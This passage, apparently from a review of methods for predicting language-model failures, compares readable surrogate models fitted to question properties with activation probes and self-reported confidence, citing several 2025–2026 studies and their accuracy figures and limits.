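Simple models fitted to input properties are most clearly useful for finding a network's weak spots. A probe can rank 10,000 questions by risk, but someone then has to read the riskiest ones and work out what they have in common, which amounts to looking for features. A three-leaf tree describes the weak spot directly, for example as long questions that need an outside fact. A developer can then collect more training data of that kind, and a user can avoid such questions.

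Demand levels are also more useful for designing tests. They show which combinations of demands a benchmark lacks and the level at which a network starts to fail more often, so a test writer knows what questions to write next, whereas a probe or a confidence estimate can only assess questions that already exist.

A surrogate can also predict performance on a task before anyone has run the network on it. An organisation may know that a planned job involves eight-step calculations and specialist law before it has finished writing any prompts. If it has a surrogate fitted to comparable tasks, it can make a rough forecast from that description. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that predicting success without the network's answer prevents a persuasive wrong answer from influencing the prediction and avoids paying for attempts that are likely to fail.

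When the network is open and the only aim is to save money, a probe may well be the better choice, because this doesn't require knowing why a question is hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to choose among five options, three of which were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

Readable features are useful even to people who prefer probes, because they show how much of a probe's success comes from recognising hard questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a small model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning to try to predict whether it would solve a logic puzzle. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.530 for a baseline that used the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Adding six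 facts about the question, such as the depth of the proof, raised the baseline to 0.681, though one of the six was which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question. Adding the activations as well raised it to 0.734, a gain that could be due to chance.

### Where it is the wrong tool

A surrogate whose only input is the question makes the same prediction for every attempt at that question, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Kirin tested whether a probe on the network's activations could do so, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same puzzle. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier given the text of the same 48 tokens did equally well, so even here the activations may not be necessary. The result comes from one model and one kind of puzzle, and a similar test on GSM8K was inconclusive.

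A network's output is better than the properties of its inputs for flagging individual errors. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, had four language models label what teachers say in lessons and briefly justify each label. A random forest given only the justifications predicted whether each label was right with an F1 score of 0.83. Justifications for wrong labels tended to contain hedging words such as "might" and "could". The score may be a little high, because several models labelled the same remarks and the random split could put those labels in both the training and test sets.

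Asking a model how confident it is after it answers can also work, depending on the model. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this on trivia questions. Llama 3 8B's confidence in its own answers predicted their correctness with 79% accuracy, compared with 78% for a classifier on its internal states and 70% for always predicting success. For Llama 2 7B, asking was 63% accurate, barely above the 62% from always making the same prediction, while the classifier again reached 78%.

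A surrogate also can't locate a mechanism, because its calculation uses nothing from inside the network. A probe shows in which layers information about success becomes available, but not that the network uses it. Kirin tried to improve the model's answers by pushing its activations along probe directions, and none of the attempts worked. To establish a mechanism, a researcher has to change something inside the network and see the predicted change in its answers. A surrogate can help choose the inputs for such an experiment.
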